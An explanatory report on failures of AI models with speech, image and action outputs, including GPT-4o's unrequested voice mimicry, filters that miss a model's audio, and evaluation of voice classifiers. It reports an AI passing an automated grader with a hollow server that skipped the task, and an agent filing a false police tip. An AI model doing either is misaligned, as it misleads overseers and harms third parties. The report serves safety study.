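# Unanticipated behaviors when AI models gain speech, image and action outputs

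## What an output modality is, and what safety rules written for text cover

GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024, can speak as well as write, and in testing it occasionally answered in an imitation of the user's own voice. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) files this voice mimicry, which no user had requested, under "unauthorized voice generation". (A system card is a developer's published report on a model's tests, known risks and safeguards.)

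An output modality is the form a model's output takes: text, speech, an image, video, or an action such as a mouse click, a command to other software or the movement of a robot arm. The chatbots of 2022 had only text. Developers have since added the other forms, and each brought failures that rules written for text did not name. A model that can see a picture may be unable to draw one. For example, Google Cloud's documentation page *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash Preview* lists text and video as both input and output for that model, images as input only, and audio as unsupported. Such lists change quickly. When Google announced the Omni family in *Introducing Gemini Omni*, it started with video and promised image and audio output later.

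### Words, pictures and sounds as tokens

A language model works on tokens, numbered pieces of text that are usually a word or part of one. From the tokens so far, the network computes a probability for every entry in its vocabulary. The software picks one entry, adds it to the end and runs the network again. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of these steps:

p(t₁, …, tₙ) = p(t₁) × p(t₂ | t₁) × … × p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

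In the formula, a token does not have to stand for a word. *Studying Image Tokenizers as Visual Languages in Unified Multimodal Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how to teach a trained text model to generate pictures. A separate program, the image tokenizer, divides a picture of 256 by 256 pixels into a grid of 16 by 16 cells. It replaces each cell with the nearest entry in a fixed codebook, which has 16,384 entries in most of their experiments, so the picture becomes a sequence of 256 numbers. The researchers add every codebook entry to the text model's vocabulary, along with markers for the start and end of a picture, and extend the network's last layer so that it can predict the new entries. These entries start as random vectors and gain meaning only through further training, here on up to 60 million samples, most of them pictures with captions. The trained model then generates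 a picture much as it generates a sentence, and a decoder turns the numbers back into pixels.

The same network can both describe pictures and draw them. *ReasonUni* (2026) writes describing as p(T | V), the probability of a text given a picture, and drawing as p(V | T), the probability of a picture given a text. A model that does both and also handles ordinary text is a unified multimodal model. Some of these models work purely by predicting numbered tokens. The survey *Unified Multimodal Understanding and Generation Models* (2025) also describes models based on diffusion, which start from random noise and remove it in steps, and hybrids of the two methods. *Efficient Reinforcement for Visual-Textual Thinking with Discrete Diffusion Model* (2026) notes that some models predict continuous vectors instead of codebook entries.

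Speech needs more tokens than writing, and most of them have little to do with words. *Towards a Japanese Full-duplex Spoken Dialogue System* (2025) describes how Moshi, an openly available speech model from the French laboratory Kyutai, encodes sound. Its encoder takes in 24,000 samples a second and produces 12.5 frames a second with eight tokens each, or 100 tokens for every second of speech. Kyutai trained the first token in each frame to keep the meaning of what the speaker says, while the other seven keep how it sounds.

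*RetroThinker* (2026) explains that Moshi handles three streams at once: the user's audio, the model's own text and the model's own audio. Every 80 milliseconds, it predicts a text token and then eight audio tokens for its speech. The model therefore receives the user's voice in the same code it uses to produce its own. OpenAI has published no comparable description of GPT-4o's audio code.

### Native models and chained systems

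Older voice products worked differently. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes the first version of ChatGPT Voice as a chain of three models. A speech recognizer turned the user's words into text, a language model wrote a reply, and a speech synthesizer read the reply aloud. In this design, only the speech recognizer receives the user's voice. The language model receives only text, and the synthesizer receives text and a setting for which voice to use, so neither can copy the user's voice.

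Engineers usually describe that loss as a defect. OpenAI complains that information is lost between the models, and *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of language models, criticizes separate components for dropping non-linguistic cues, presumably including tone and hesitation. The loss also protected against voice mimicry, although nobody designed it for that purpose.

A native multimodal model takes in and generates several modalities itself. GPT-4o is an example, because OpenAI trained a single network on text, vision and audio together. Since the network generates the voice, the developer has to train it to keep to a preset voice, one of the voices approved for the product. The developer can also add an output classifier, a separate model that checks the output and can block it. ChatGPT has nine preset voices. Li and Crew (2026) announced more than 2,000 for Google's voice products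 in *Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate*.

Many current systems are partly native and partly chained. GPT-Live-1, the model now behind ChatGPT Voice for paying users, listens and speaks in one network but passes harder work to a text model. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) lists GPT-6 Astra among the examples of such a text model and says developers can also use another company's model. If such a system books the wrong flight and also speaks in the wrong voice, the two mistakes probably come from different networks.

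GPT-Live-1 is also a full-duplex model, one that listens and speaks at the same time. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* traces the term to telecommunications, where a telephone is full-duplex because it transmits and receives at once, and a walkie-talkie is half-duplex because people take turns. *D2* (2026) represents a conversation as a series of pairs (Xᵢ, Yᵢ), where Xᵢ is what the user has just said and Yᵢ is the model's output. Each Xᵢ is a complete turn in a half-duplex model, but a short slice of sound in a full-duplex one. D2's slices can be as short as 80 to 100 milliseconds, and at that length a ten-second turn becomes 100 or more of them.

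Full-duplex speech and native speech are different properties. *Noise Adaptive Streaming Audio-Visual Speech Token Enhancement for Robust Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue* (2026) notes that some full-duplex systems still use separate modules for listening and speaking. ChatGPT's earlier Advanced Voice Mode ran on a single model but waited for its turn, and it could mistake a short pause for the end of the user's turn. Full-duplex operation adds a new kind of output. OpenAI explains that GPT-Live chooses many times a second whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or invoke a tool. The model's outputs now include silence and interruption, which no transcript shows well.

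### Actions, and the objection that a tool call is only text

A tool call is a piece of structured text, typically the name of a function and the values to give it. A separate program reads the text and runs the function. In computer use, the model receives screenshots and returns clicks and keystrokes. In robot control, it receives camera images and returns numbers that set the movement of an arm or a gripper. A model that works on a task through a series of such actions is called an agent.

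A tool call is not a new modality in form, because it consists of the same tokens as an email, and any filter that can read the email can read the call. But a machine executes the tool call, and the consequences depend on the machine. A command that deletes a folder is harmless in a programming tutorial and may be disastrous in a live terminal, and a filter that sees only the command cannot tell the two apart. A click is even harder for a filter to judge, because it is just a pair of screen coordinates.

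OpenAI's risk assessments depend on what a model's text output is connected to. OpenAI reports that when testers connected GPT-4o to tools, its text output created login keys and opened sessions on other computers. Two years later, OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) called the cybersecurity risk from the voice models themselves highly constrained, because they lack broad access to tools of their own and cannot execute code. The company promised to reassess before it enables more tools. OpenAI's sample code for developers connects GPT-Live-1 to the coding agent Codex. One setting lets Codex read files but not change them, and another means it never stops to ask for approval. Changing the first setting would alter what a sentence from the model can do, without changing the model.

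### What the text-era rules sorted

In August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, Markov, Zhang and colleagues described the categories behind OpenAI's moderation service in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*. The five categories were sexual content, hateful content, violence, self-harm and harassment. Most were subdivided by severity. Hateful content, for example, ranged from neutral statements about a group, which the system allowed, through derogatory stereotypes to threats and calls for violence. The classifier checked each text against eight labels: the five categories and the most serious subcategory of three of them. Markov, Zhang and colleagues noted that context matters, since "I will kill you" counts as violence but may be acceptable in fiction.

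Other companies drew up similar lists. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), from an industry consortium that builds benchmarks, compared several of them. Microsoft's Azure filter covered hate and fairness, sexual content, violence and self-harm. The company Hive added categories such as spam, gibberish and phone numbers. All of these categories describe what a text says.

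Checking only the words was reasonable for text, since a written reply has no voice or face, but it is not enough for speech. OpenAI ran its existing moderation model over transcripts of GPT-4o's audio, and a transcript reads the same whether the reply came in a preset voice or in the user's. OpenAI acknowledged that text does not capture some features of audio, including background noises, sound effects and an unexpected voice. Images have an equivalent problem with faces, since the caption "a man at a podium" could describe either an invented man or a sitting president.

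Usage policies went further than moderation categories, and some of their rules addressed more than content. The 15 February version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2023) banned hateful and violent content, malware, fraud, political campaigning, violations of privacy, tailored legal or financial advice without review by a qualified person, and activity with a high risk of physical harm. Several of these bans concerned consequences. Another clause dealt with identity, requiring products that simulated another person to have that person's consent or a clear label, with an exception for chatbots depicting historical figures.

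That clause could plausibly cover a cloned voice or a fake photograph. But it is a rule for people who build products, and the list of banned activities likewise covers only what people do with a model. A model that starts imitating a customer's voice unprompted, or deletes a folder that nobody mentioned, falls outside both unless someone stretches the wording. *Not My Voice!* (2024), a study of incidents with speech generators, instead sorts harms by how people are exposed to them: as the subject of the speech, as someone interacting with the system, as someone who suffers from its use, or as someone whom it excludes. A person whose voice a model copies clearly fits that scheme, whatever the model says in it.

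### Four meanings of "unanticipated"

People call a behavior unanticipated when they may mean any of four things, and different evidence settles each.

- No policy named it. Anyone can check this by reading the policies of the time.
- No test looked for it. This takes knowledge of the test suite, and of how the tests were scored.
- The developer did not predict it. Outsiders can rarely establish this, because companies seldom publish their internal forecasts.
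- Nobody predicted it. One earlier paper that describes the behavior is enough to refute this.

In practice, one meaning can apply without the other. OpenAI converted written test questions into synthetic speech for GPT-4o, and warned in the same document that such tests may miss intonation, background noise and people talking over each other. The converted tests lacked those conditions, but the developer had clearly thought of them. Voice-native evaluations, which start from the way people talk to a model, came later. Red teaming, in which people deliberately look for harmful or unexpected behavior, makes the second meaning even less clear, because a red teamer can find something that no one had listed.

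In misuse, a user requests a harmful output and the model supplies it, whereas spontaneous behavior is output that no user requested, such as voice mimicry. OpenAI made roughly this distinction between voice generation in "adversarial" and "non-adversarial" situations.

Developers rely heavily on refusals to prevent misuse. Models learn to refuse in post-training, the stage after their initial learning from data. Two common measurements test these refusals. Refusal transfer is the degree to which refusals learned in text also occur when the output is speech, an image or an action, and attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful test requests that yield a policy-violating output. Neither measurement covers spontaneous behavior, because it involves no harmful request for the model to refuse. A model could score perfectly on both and still reply to users in an imitation of their own voices.

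If a user uploads a recording of a colleague and asks GPT-4o to read a message in that colleague's voice, this is clearly misuse, and it does not count as unanticipated in any of the four senses. The 2023 policy had a clause on simulated persons, OpenAI's red teamers covered impersonation, and OpenAI had already identified very similar risks with Voice Engine, its earlier speech synthesizer.

Tests of GPT-4o as an agent provide a harder case. The tasks included loading an open language model onto a cloud account so that other programs could query it. OpenAI found that a few attempts passed the automated grader without accomplishing the task. In one, GPT-4o started a web server with the right interface but ignored the requirement that a language model produce the answers. No category in the 2022 taxonomy fits this failure. The automated grader missed it, and people noticed it only by reading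 the records. Perhaps OpenAI expected false passes, since it had someone check, though it published no forecast. This kind of failure had been predicted, since reinforcement learning researchers had for years described programs that satisfy the scoring rule without doing the work.

It is also not obvious whether the hollow server counts as spontaneous. The testers asked for a server and got one, but nobody asked for the language model to be missing. The distinction is best applied to the feature that went wrong rather than to the whole output. By that standard the failure was spontaneous, although it may have been due to incompetence rather than a shortcut.

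## Why models can be expected to misbehave in new outputs

A developer who adds speech to a text model can predict some of its failures before testing, from how the model learned and the setting in which it runs. These predictions rest on five mechanisms, none of which requires the model to have aims of its own. The model may continue in the wrong person's voice, convey things that a transcript doesn't record, or reproduce leftover material from its training recordings. It may also receive its own outputs as inputs, and a machine may act on what it says. Researchers have measured parts of the first three mechanisms, but the case for the last two still rests mostly on argument.

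### Continuing the wrong voice

A speech model first learns to predict the next sound in a very large number of recordings. Many of these are conversations, and to predict an interview well, the model must be able to continue either person's voice. Post-training then teaches it to speak as only one participant. The continuation account depends on the assumption that the model can still continue either voice after post-training. The user's voice also stays in the context, the stretch of conversation the model predicts from.

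Suppose that only two voices are possible. The prediction at each step is then a weighted sum:

P(next sound) = P(assistant speaks) × P(sound | assistant's voice) + P(user speaks) × P(sound | user's voice)

No network needs to compute these four terms separately, but one that predicts two-person recordings well must approximate their sum. Take a sound that is typical of the user, with a probability of 0.2 in the user's voice and 0.0001 in the assistant's. Suppose also that when the assistant should reply, the model gives a weight of only 0.001 to the user speaking instead. (All these numbers are invented.) The probability of the sound is

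0.999 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.2 ≈ 0.0003

Now a burst of noise hides the end of the user's sentence, so it is less clear that the user has finished. If the weight on the user rises to 0.05, the probability becomes

0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.2 ≈ 0.0101

That is about 34 times as high, although neither voice has changed.

If the software happens to pick a sound that fits the user's voice, that sound becomes part of the context and changes how likely each speaker is to come next. By Bayes' rule, the new weight on the user is the user's share of the sound's total probability, which is about two thirds in the quiet case and 99% in the noisy one. People rarely change voices in the middle of a word, so the next sound will probably be in the user's voice too. The model should therefore slip into the user's voice rarely, but each slip should last for a phrase or more.

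A text chatbot sometimes finishes its answer and then writes the user's next question. This looks like a formatting fault because the extra words follow a marker that opens the user's turn, and software can cut the output there. When a speech model makes the same mistake, there is no visible marker, and users hear what sounds like their own voice saying things they never said.

OpenAI has published no confirmed cause for GPT-4o's voice mimicry, so the explanation that the model was continuing the audio in its context is an inference. The training supports this explanation, because OpenAI put a sample of the preset voice in the system message, the instructions that come before a conversation, and trained the model to reply in that voice. GPT-4o therefore seems to get its intended voice by following a recording in its context, which also contains the user's recorded speech.

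Researchers had shown two years earlier that audio models could continue a stranger's voice. Borsos, Marinier and colleagues (2022), in *AudioLM*, trained a model on 60,000 hours of English speech without transcripts or speaker labels. They gave it three seconds of speech from people who were not in the training data, and it generated the next seven seconds. A separate classifier recognized the same speaker in 92.6% of the continuations. Human listeners, asked whether a continuation was real or synthetic, were right 51.2% of the time, no better than guessing.

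Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) came close to stating the mechanism in *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers*, where they explained that during training, any earlier stretch of audio acts as a prompt for what follows. Their model, VALL-E, reads a text aloud in the voice of a three-second recording. When they removed the recording from the first of the model's two stages, the output's similarity to the speaker fell from 0.585 to 0.236. (Pairs of real recordings of one person scored 0.754.) In a test on other speakers, lengthening the recording from three seconds to ten raised the similarity from 0.382 to 0.484. If continuation explains voice mimicry, the imitation should also improve the longer a user has been talking. In June 2024, two months before OpenAI described GPT-4o's mimicry, *VALL-E 2* presented a successor as the first system of its kind to reach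 human parity.

These systems are designed to imitate voices, and more recent ones have simpler designs. *MimicLM* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) added 6,561 speech tokens to the vocabulary of Qwen2, a text model, and gave it two clips, one for the words and one for the voice. Listeners rated the output's similarity to the second speaker at 4.62 out of 5. The model had both people's speech in its context, with a marker to distinguish the two clips. A voice assistant similarly has to distinguish its own turns from the user's. Because it generates speech by continuing its context, it can be expected to mimic the user when that distinction becomes unclear.

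The best evidence that continuation is not a common failure comes from *Moshi* (2024), in which Kyutai researchers generated 100 hours of conversation between their model, Moshi, and a second synthetic speaker. They compared each of Moshi's later segments with both speakers' opening segments. Moshi's voice was closer to its own opening in 10,249 segments and closer to the other speaker's in 133, or 1.3%. The share did not grow as the conversations went on. The researchers concluded that using one consistent voice in post-training is enough to make the model keep it. A 1.3% rate of mimicry would be a lot in a product with millions of users, but some of the 133 segments may reflect measurement error instead. Moshi's separate stream for the user's audio may also help, since it should make the model less likely to mix up the two speakers when there is noise.

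Voices also drift when there is nobody to copy. *A Novel Automatic Framework for Speaker Drift Detection in Synthesized Speech* (2026) treats gradual voice changes within a single synthetic utterance as a separate problem. *NemotronLabs VoiceChat* (2026) links drift in long conversations mainly to voices the model takes from a sample rather than from its training. In *Reproducing the Speech Labels of Qwen3-Omni's Talker*, Chen (2026) trained an open model to speak in two new voices, one English and one Chinese. When the questions were spoken in English, the English voice drifted toward the Chinese speaker's, which was not part of the conversation.

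A reply in the wrong voice is therefore weak evidence for the continuation account unless the voice is the user's. A developer could test the account by asking a model the same question in twenty different voices, with and without noise, and comparing each wrong-voice reply with all twenty. If these replies resemble the voice used to ask the question no more than they resemble the other nineteen voices, the continuation account is wrong.

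### What a transcript leaves out

OpenAI acknowledged that a transcript of GPT-4o's speech does not show when the model uses an unexpected voice. A better filter on the words would not help, because a filter that reads only transcripts must give the same result for every sound with the same transcript. Some harmful outputs can therefore be expected to pass every check on their words, such as a kind remark in a mocking tone or a real person's likeness under a harmless caption.

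*AudioLM* shows that a model can reproduce what someone says without reproducing their voice, or the voice without coherent speech. The model uses semantic tokens, which mostly hold what someone says, and acoustic tokens, which hold the details of the sound. Borsos and colleagues kept the semantic tokens of a recording and had the model generate new acoustic ones. A speech recognizer got 6.0% of the words wrong, compared with 2.5% for the original recordings, so most of the content was preserved. But a classifier recognized the original speaker in only 3.2% of cases. A model that they trained on acoustic tokens alone kept the voice and the sound of the room but produced babble.

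Speech and pictures also have to include details that writing can leave out. A written story can mention a doctor without giving an age, a face or an accent, but a picture of the doctor needs a face and a spoken line needs an accent. The model has to choose these details, and training on text offers little guidance on how to choose them.

Some developers now keep this extra information deliberately. *MiMo-Audio* (2025), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, rejects speech codes that lose anything beyond the words, and describes training on more than 100 million hours of audio. In its comparison of audio tokenizers, Chinese recordings rebuilt from MiMo-Audio's tokens scored 0.89 for similarity to the original speaker's voice, compared with 0.73 for Moshi's tokenizer and only 0.33 for that of GLM-4-Voice, another Chinese model. If the continuation account is right, a model that receives users' speech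 only through tokens like GLM-4-Voice's should hardly ever mimic their voices, because those tokens give it little to copy.

Full-duplex models retain information that identifies the user, even deep in the network. In *Privacy-Preserving End-to-End Full-Duplex Speech Dialogue Models*, Kuzmin, Zhong and colleagues (2026) examined hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer of a network passes to the next. They trained a separate program to judge from these numbers alone whether two recordings came from the same person. They measured its equal error rate, which is the error rate when false matches and false rejections are equally common. Guessing gives 50%. For Moshi the rate was 6.4%, with little difference between early and late layers. The hidden states of SALM-Duplex, another full-duplex model, revealed less about identity. The rate was 11.2% with an encoder built to reconstruct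 sound and 28.5% with one that came from speech recognition, where the speaker's identity hardly matters.

Information can be present without affecting the output. The study did not examine the voices in which the models replied, but its method could test whether the information affects them. Kuzmin and colleagues also disguised users' voices before passing them to the models, which raised Moshi's error rate to 36.9%. If a model continues the audio it receives, any mimicry in that setup should copy the disguised voice.

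The transcript argument would be much weaker if people who heard a model's outputs and people who only read them objected to nearly the same ones. This is hard to find out because developers tend to test the text of a model's speech rather than the audio. Kyutai's researchers, for example, noted that irony and tone carry meaning in speech, but they measured Moshi's toxicity only on its text.

### Leftovers from training recordings

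The recordings used to train speech models contain sounds that users don't want from an assistant, such as podcast jingles, advertisements and audience laughter. During training, a model is correct to predict these sounds when they come next in a recording. Audience laughter is the right continuation after a joke on a talk show, but it would be strange in a phone call. *MiMo-Audio* lists talk shows, debates and game commentaries among the formats that its base model can generate, some with several speakers. An assistant built on such a model has to learn not to add these sounds or extra speakers to its replies.

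If this mechanism is right, models should sometimes make sounds that would fit some kind of recording but not the conversation, and the sounds most common in the training data should appear most often. ChatGPT's voice mode has produced sounds resembling advertisements, which is consistent with this explanation. Experiments that changed the training data provide better evidence.

Kyutai's researchers searched Moshi's training data for the most repeated audio and chose a 16-second segment. An early version of the model, trained on the raw data, sometimes reproduced the segment unprompted. After the researchers removed frequent duplicates from the data and retrained the model, it did not reproduce the segment in 100,000 attempts, even when they played it the first three seconds. Post-training for conversation also seemed to suppress the segment, which did not appear in 1,000 attempts, but the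 researchers warned that further training might undo this. They also noted that a speech model can repeat a voice or a background melody along with the words.

Chen's study of Qwen3-Omni traced a stray sound, almost by accident, to a popular software library that encodes the last 80 milliseconds of most recordings incorrectly. About half of the training examples that Chen prepared with the library therefore ended in a short burst of noise. After fine-tuning on them, the model ended 44% to 55% of its sentences with such a burst. When Chen padded the recordings with silence before encoding them, the figure fell to 0.3% or less. Half is a far larger share than any advertisement could have in ordinary training data, so we can't use the experiment to estimate how often jingles should return. It does show that the usual measurements can miss a leftover completely, since scores for intelligibility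 and voice similarity were about the same with the bursts as without them.

Cleaning the training data should make sounds such as jingles and applause rarer. If a model trained only on studio recordings of single speakers still produced them, the sounds would need another explanation. However, filters can hide the evidence. OpenAI built filters to block music in GPT-4o's output and told the first version of Advanced Voice Mode not to sing. It did this to avoid copyrighted material, but these measures would also have suppressed sounds carried over from the training data.

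### Outputs that come back as inputs

When a voice assistant talks through a loudspeaker, its microphone can pick up the speech. Echo cancellation removes most of this echo, but not always all of it. What remains arrives as user input, so the model may mistake it for the user's speech and reply to it. A text model also reads its own earlier words, but the software labels them as the model's.

If each reply has probability r of triggering another, the expected number of extra replies is r + r² + r³ + …, which equals r / (1 − r). When r is 0.1, this averages one extra reply for every nine conversations in which this can happen. When r is 0.9, it averages nine per conversation, and the number grows without limit as r approaches 1. Slightly worse echo cancellation could therefore turn an occasional extra reply into a loop. Full-duplex models should be more exposed, since a turn-taking model can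 ignore the microphone while it speaks. An echo also puts the assistant's own voice into the user's channel, which makes the voice a less reliable clue to who is speaking.

There is little direct evidence. OpenAI mentioned anecdotal signs that GPT-4o's safety training held up less well with background noise, echoes or interruptions, but gave no rates. Loops in Google's Gemini Live may happen because the microphone picks up the assistant's own speech. Headphones are an easy way to test this, because they keep that speech away from the microphone. If a loop continues with headphones on, it must have another cause.

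An agent that writes a mistaken note in a file may treat the note as established fact when it later reads the file. If so, labeling everything the agent wrote as its own should reduce such errors.

### Words that a machine executes

In a chat, a model's words take effect only through a person, who can notice that a statement is false or simply not act on it. When the model acts directly, its output takes effect without that check. A model that makes up a story about a crime in a chat has only written fiction, but in 2026 an agent entered such a story into a police website and so filed a false tip.

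The expected harm from an error is its probability multiplied by its cost, and connecting an unchanged model to a tool raises the cost. The number of chances also grows. Suppose that one action in a thousand is wrong and that errors are independent. The probability of at least one error in a task with 200 actions is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

An error rate that looks excellent for single replies may be poor for an agent that works all afternoon.

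Damage should therefore increase with an agent's permissions even if its error rate stays the same, and asking a person to approve risky steps should reduce it. However, a model that can tell from the context that a command will run might be more careful than it is in a chat. If agents made errors so much less often than chatbots that total harm did not rise, this mechanism would not matter in practice.

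### Why a shared network might behave well anyway

A native multimodal model uses one network for its different outputs, which is a reason to expect good behavior in one output to carry over to another. To refuse a request, the network has to represent what the person is asking for. If a spoken request and its written equivalent lead to similar hidden states, training the model to refuse one should also teach it to refuse the other. The argument is especially strong for a model like Moshi, which writes each word of a refusal just before speaking it.

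Some of what a model learns in text does carry over to speech. *MiMo-Audio* found that its base model answered spoken exam questions almost as well as written ones, and OpenAI found that GPT-4o's refusals carried over well from text to speech. The model in *NemotronLabs VoiceChat* refused all 520 harmful spoken requests, but this is not evidence of transfer from text, because its developers had trained it on spoken safety examples.

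Shared weights explain what a model says better than how it sounds, because written training examples contain no voices and so cannot directly teach a model which one to use. Many models also share fewer weights between outputs than this explanation requires. In Qwen3-Omni, a network called the Thinker writes the words, and a smaller one, the Talker, turns them into sound. Safety training in the Thinker could therefore change the words of a spoken reply without changing the voice. Shared weights can also spread unwanted changes. After Chen trained two new voices into the Talker, two of the model's preset voices also began to sound like the new speakers.

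The shared-network view predicts that a model will refuse a harmful request in speech about as often as it does in writing. The five mechanisms give little reason to doubt this, provided the recording is clean and the harm lies in the words. The predictions differ for behavior that has no examples in text, such as copying a user's voice. If good behavior generalizes, a model that has learned in writing not to impersonate people should also copy users' voices less often, and better text training should reduce the copying further. If the copying comes from continuation, only training on sound will help, such as Kyutai's use of one consistent voice. A developer could test which prediction is right by training two copies of a speech model further against impersonation, one in text only and the other in audio, and counting how often each then replies in the user's voice.

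## What developers' tests found in speech and actions

Developers' tests usually provide the first evidence about a new type of output, because nobody else has the model yet. But developers choose which results to publish about their own products, and they often leave out details needed to interpret a score. OpenAI and Kyutai have published the fullest accounts of speech tests. For actions, OpenAI's tests of its text model GPT-5.5 measured accidental damage directly.

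### How voice mimicry came to light

More than 100 outside red teamers, who spoke 45 languages between them, tested GPT-4o for OpenAI in four phases from early March to late June 2024. Ten people started on an early version that took in text and audio, and each conversation was limited to one question and answer. Thirty people then tested a version that had the first safety measures and also took in images, and some of their conversations were longer. In the third phase, 65 people tested versions that were close to final and could also produce images. The fourth phase, also with 65 people, was the first in which testers used the iPhone app and talked to the model in real time.

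OpenAI asked the red teamers to explore what the model could do, look for new risks and attack the safety measures. Their topics included impersonation and fraud, but a tester who asks the model to impersonate someone is not looking for cases where it mimics people without being asked.

OpenAI described the cases as rare and unintentional and published a recording of one, in which the model shouts "No!" and then continues the sentence in a voice similar to the red teamer's. The company linked some cases to very short, often inaudible user messages, which people produce when they cough or use the model hands-free in a noisy car. It added that live speech involves more turns than text, and that more of these turns are cut off or malformed.

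This fits the continuation account, in which mimicry becomes more likely when it is unclear whose turn it is. But it is only a correlation in some of the cases, and OpenAI gave no counts. If the pattern holds, the live conversations of the fourth phase were a much better place to look for mimicry than the single-question conversations of the first. OpenAI has not said in which phase the first case appeared.

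Nor did it publish a rate. If a fault occurs in a share p of conversations, the probability of seeing it at least once in n conversations is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 100 red teamers had 100 conversations each (OpenAI has not published the real number), a fault that occurs once in 10,000 conversations would appear once on average, with a 63% chance of appearing at least once. OpenAI saw several cases of mimicry, so either it was more common than one in 10,000 during testing, or the testers had many more than 10,000 conversations.

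### The voice classifier and its false alarms

OpenAI responded by using voice actors' recordings of the preset voices in post-training as examples of ideal answers. It also built an output classifier that checks, while the model is speaking, whether the speaker in the generated audio matches the chosen preset voice. If the voices don't match, the classifier blocks the output and the conversation ends. OpenAI acknowledged that unintentional voice generation was still a weakness of the model itself, so its claim that the remaining risk was minimal depends on the classifier.

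OpenAI tested the classifier on speech in the other preset voices, clips in which the model had copied a voice from its input, and various recordings of people. The company reported that the classifier caught 100% of "meaningful" deviations, but did not define the term. Precision was 0.96 for English and 0.95 for other languages, and recall was 1.0 for both.

Recall is the share of real deviations that the classifier catches. A perfect score is more convincing when the test contains many deviations, but OpenAI did not publish how many its test contained. If a classifier catches all n deviations in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. That would be 1% with 300 deviations and 10% with 30.

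Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and it depends on how common the fault is. Let π be the share of conversations with a real deviation, r the recall, and f the share of normal conversations that set off a false alarm. Then

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

OpenAI did not publish π for its test. If half of the clips were deviations, then with a recall of 1 the formula becomes 0.96 = 1 / (1 + f), and f is about 4.2%. If one in 10,000 everyday conversations contains a real deviation, the same classifier would give one correct alarm and about 417 false ones per 10,000 conversations. Its precision would fall from 96% to 0.24% because deviations are rarer in everyday use.

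Both assumptions matter a great deal. The table gives the number of false alarms per correct alarm, always starting from a measured precision of 0.96 and a recall of 1.

| Deviations among the test clips | If 1 conversation in 100 has a deviation | If 1 in 1,000 does | If 1 in 10,000 does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 4.1 | 42 | 417 |
| One in ten | 0.46 | 4.6 | 46 |
| One in a hundred | 0.04 | 0.42 | 4.2 |

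If half of the clips were deviations, and the product used the same settings as the test, about one normal conversation in 24 would end by mistake. Users would hardly have put up with that, so the test probably contained a smaller share of deviations, or OpenAI made the classifier less sensitive in the product.

OpenAI had a reason to accept some false alarms, because users can restart a conversation that was ended by mistake, whereas a missed deviation lets them hear a copy of their own voice. The company acknowledged that it was disconnecting more non-English conversations than necessary. If deviations made up half of the test samples, the non-English precision of 0.95 implies a false-alarm rate of 5.3%, about a quarter higher than in English. OpenAI had noticed the difference between languages in the red teamers' recordings, which it reused to test the classifier.

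### Faults that a voice check misses

The classifier can only detect a change of speaker. Red teamers also heard GPT-4o speak some languages with a foreign accent. Checks on the speaker and the transcript would probably both miss this, because the voice may be the correct preset and every word may be right. OpenAI listed the accents among the problems it had not fully solved. When it launched GPT-Live two years later, it still warned of non-native accents in certain languages.

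OpenAI decided to restrict erotic and violent speech because it may affect people more when they hear it than when they read it. It enforced the restriction by running its text moderation model on a transcript of the user's request. OpenAI noted that it had not designed the restriction for sounds without words, such as moans, screams or gunshots, and cited only "some evidence" that the model refused requests for sound effects in general. That evidence concerns misuse, and a filter on requests would not stop a scream that nobody requested.

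OpenAI gave GPT-4o the same tasks in three preset voices and in 27 voices based on English speakers from many countries, while the assistant always used the preset voice called Shimmer. The model's refusals did not vary with the speaker's voice. OpenAI scored only the text of GPT-4o's replies, except in tests specifically about sound, so the experiment did not measure whether Shimmer began to sound like the person speaking. Its audio would have been well suited to studying this kind of mimicry.

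### What Kyutai measured in Moshi

Kyutai did publish a rate, the 1.3% of Moshi's segments that sounded closer to the other speaker. To get this figure, the researchers used a speaker-verification model called WavLM, which turns a stretch of speech into a list of numbers that represents the voice. They compared two lists by their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

A segment counted as a mismatch if this number was higher for the other speaker's opening segment than for Moshi's.

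The method is narrower than OpenAI's classifier. If Moshi had switched to a third voice, the segment would have counted as Moshi's whenever it was even slightly closer to Moshi's opening than to the second speaker's voice. The second speaker was also synthetic, so the conversations probably had little of the coughing and road noise that OpenAI linked to mimicry. For both reasons, the rate of unwanted voices with real users could be higher than 1.3%, although measurement error may have inflated that figure.

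The evidence that mimicry does not grow over time covers less than a minute of conversation, although the Moshi model can hold one for five minutes. *Moshi* gives results for segments that began between 20 and 45 seconds into a conversation, grouped into five-second windows. The model kept its own voice in 98.4% of segments in the first window and 99.3% in the last.

These windows also do not include all the mismatches. They contain 10,051 segments and, based on the rounded percentages, about 97 mismatches. The overall total is 133 mismatches in 10,382 segments. If all of these segments come from the same pool, the other 331 contain about 36 mismatches, a rate of roughly 11%. The researchers left out everything before 15 seconds, so those segments must have begun between 15 and 20 seconds or after 45. If most of them began after 45 seconds, the conclusion that the voice stays stable would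 be in some doubt.

Kyutai also found faults that appeared only after it compressed Moshi by storing the model's weights with fewer bits. Developers often do this so that a model can run on cheaper hardware. The researchers had the full version of Moshi begin a recording and a compressed version continue it. They did this 500 times for each compressed version and scored the sound with MOSNet, a program that predicts how people would rate speech quality. The scores changed little down to 4 bits. Below that, the researchers could hear serious faults, including repetitive speech, that barely affected the scores.

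They then built another measure from token entropy, which is roughly how varied the tokens are over a stretch of output. Unusual entropy helped them detect gibberish, noisy audio, background noise and repetition. In the uncompressed model, 95.8% of stretches of about five seconds had none of these faults. The figure was 94% or more at 4 bits, 63% to 81% at 3 bits, and 6% to 45% at 2 bits, depending on how finely the researchers divided the weights.

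A company that tests the full model and releases a compressed one could therefore ship faults that its tests could not have revealed. Moshi's score on written exam questions fell by 5 to 10 points when the model was compressed to 4 bits, while its sound was still good, so a text test would have given a warning. But the lower score would have given no reason to expect background noise.

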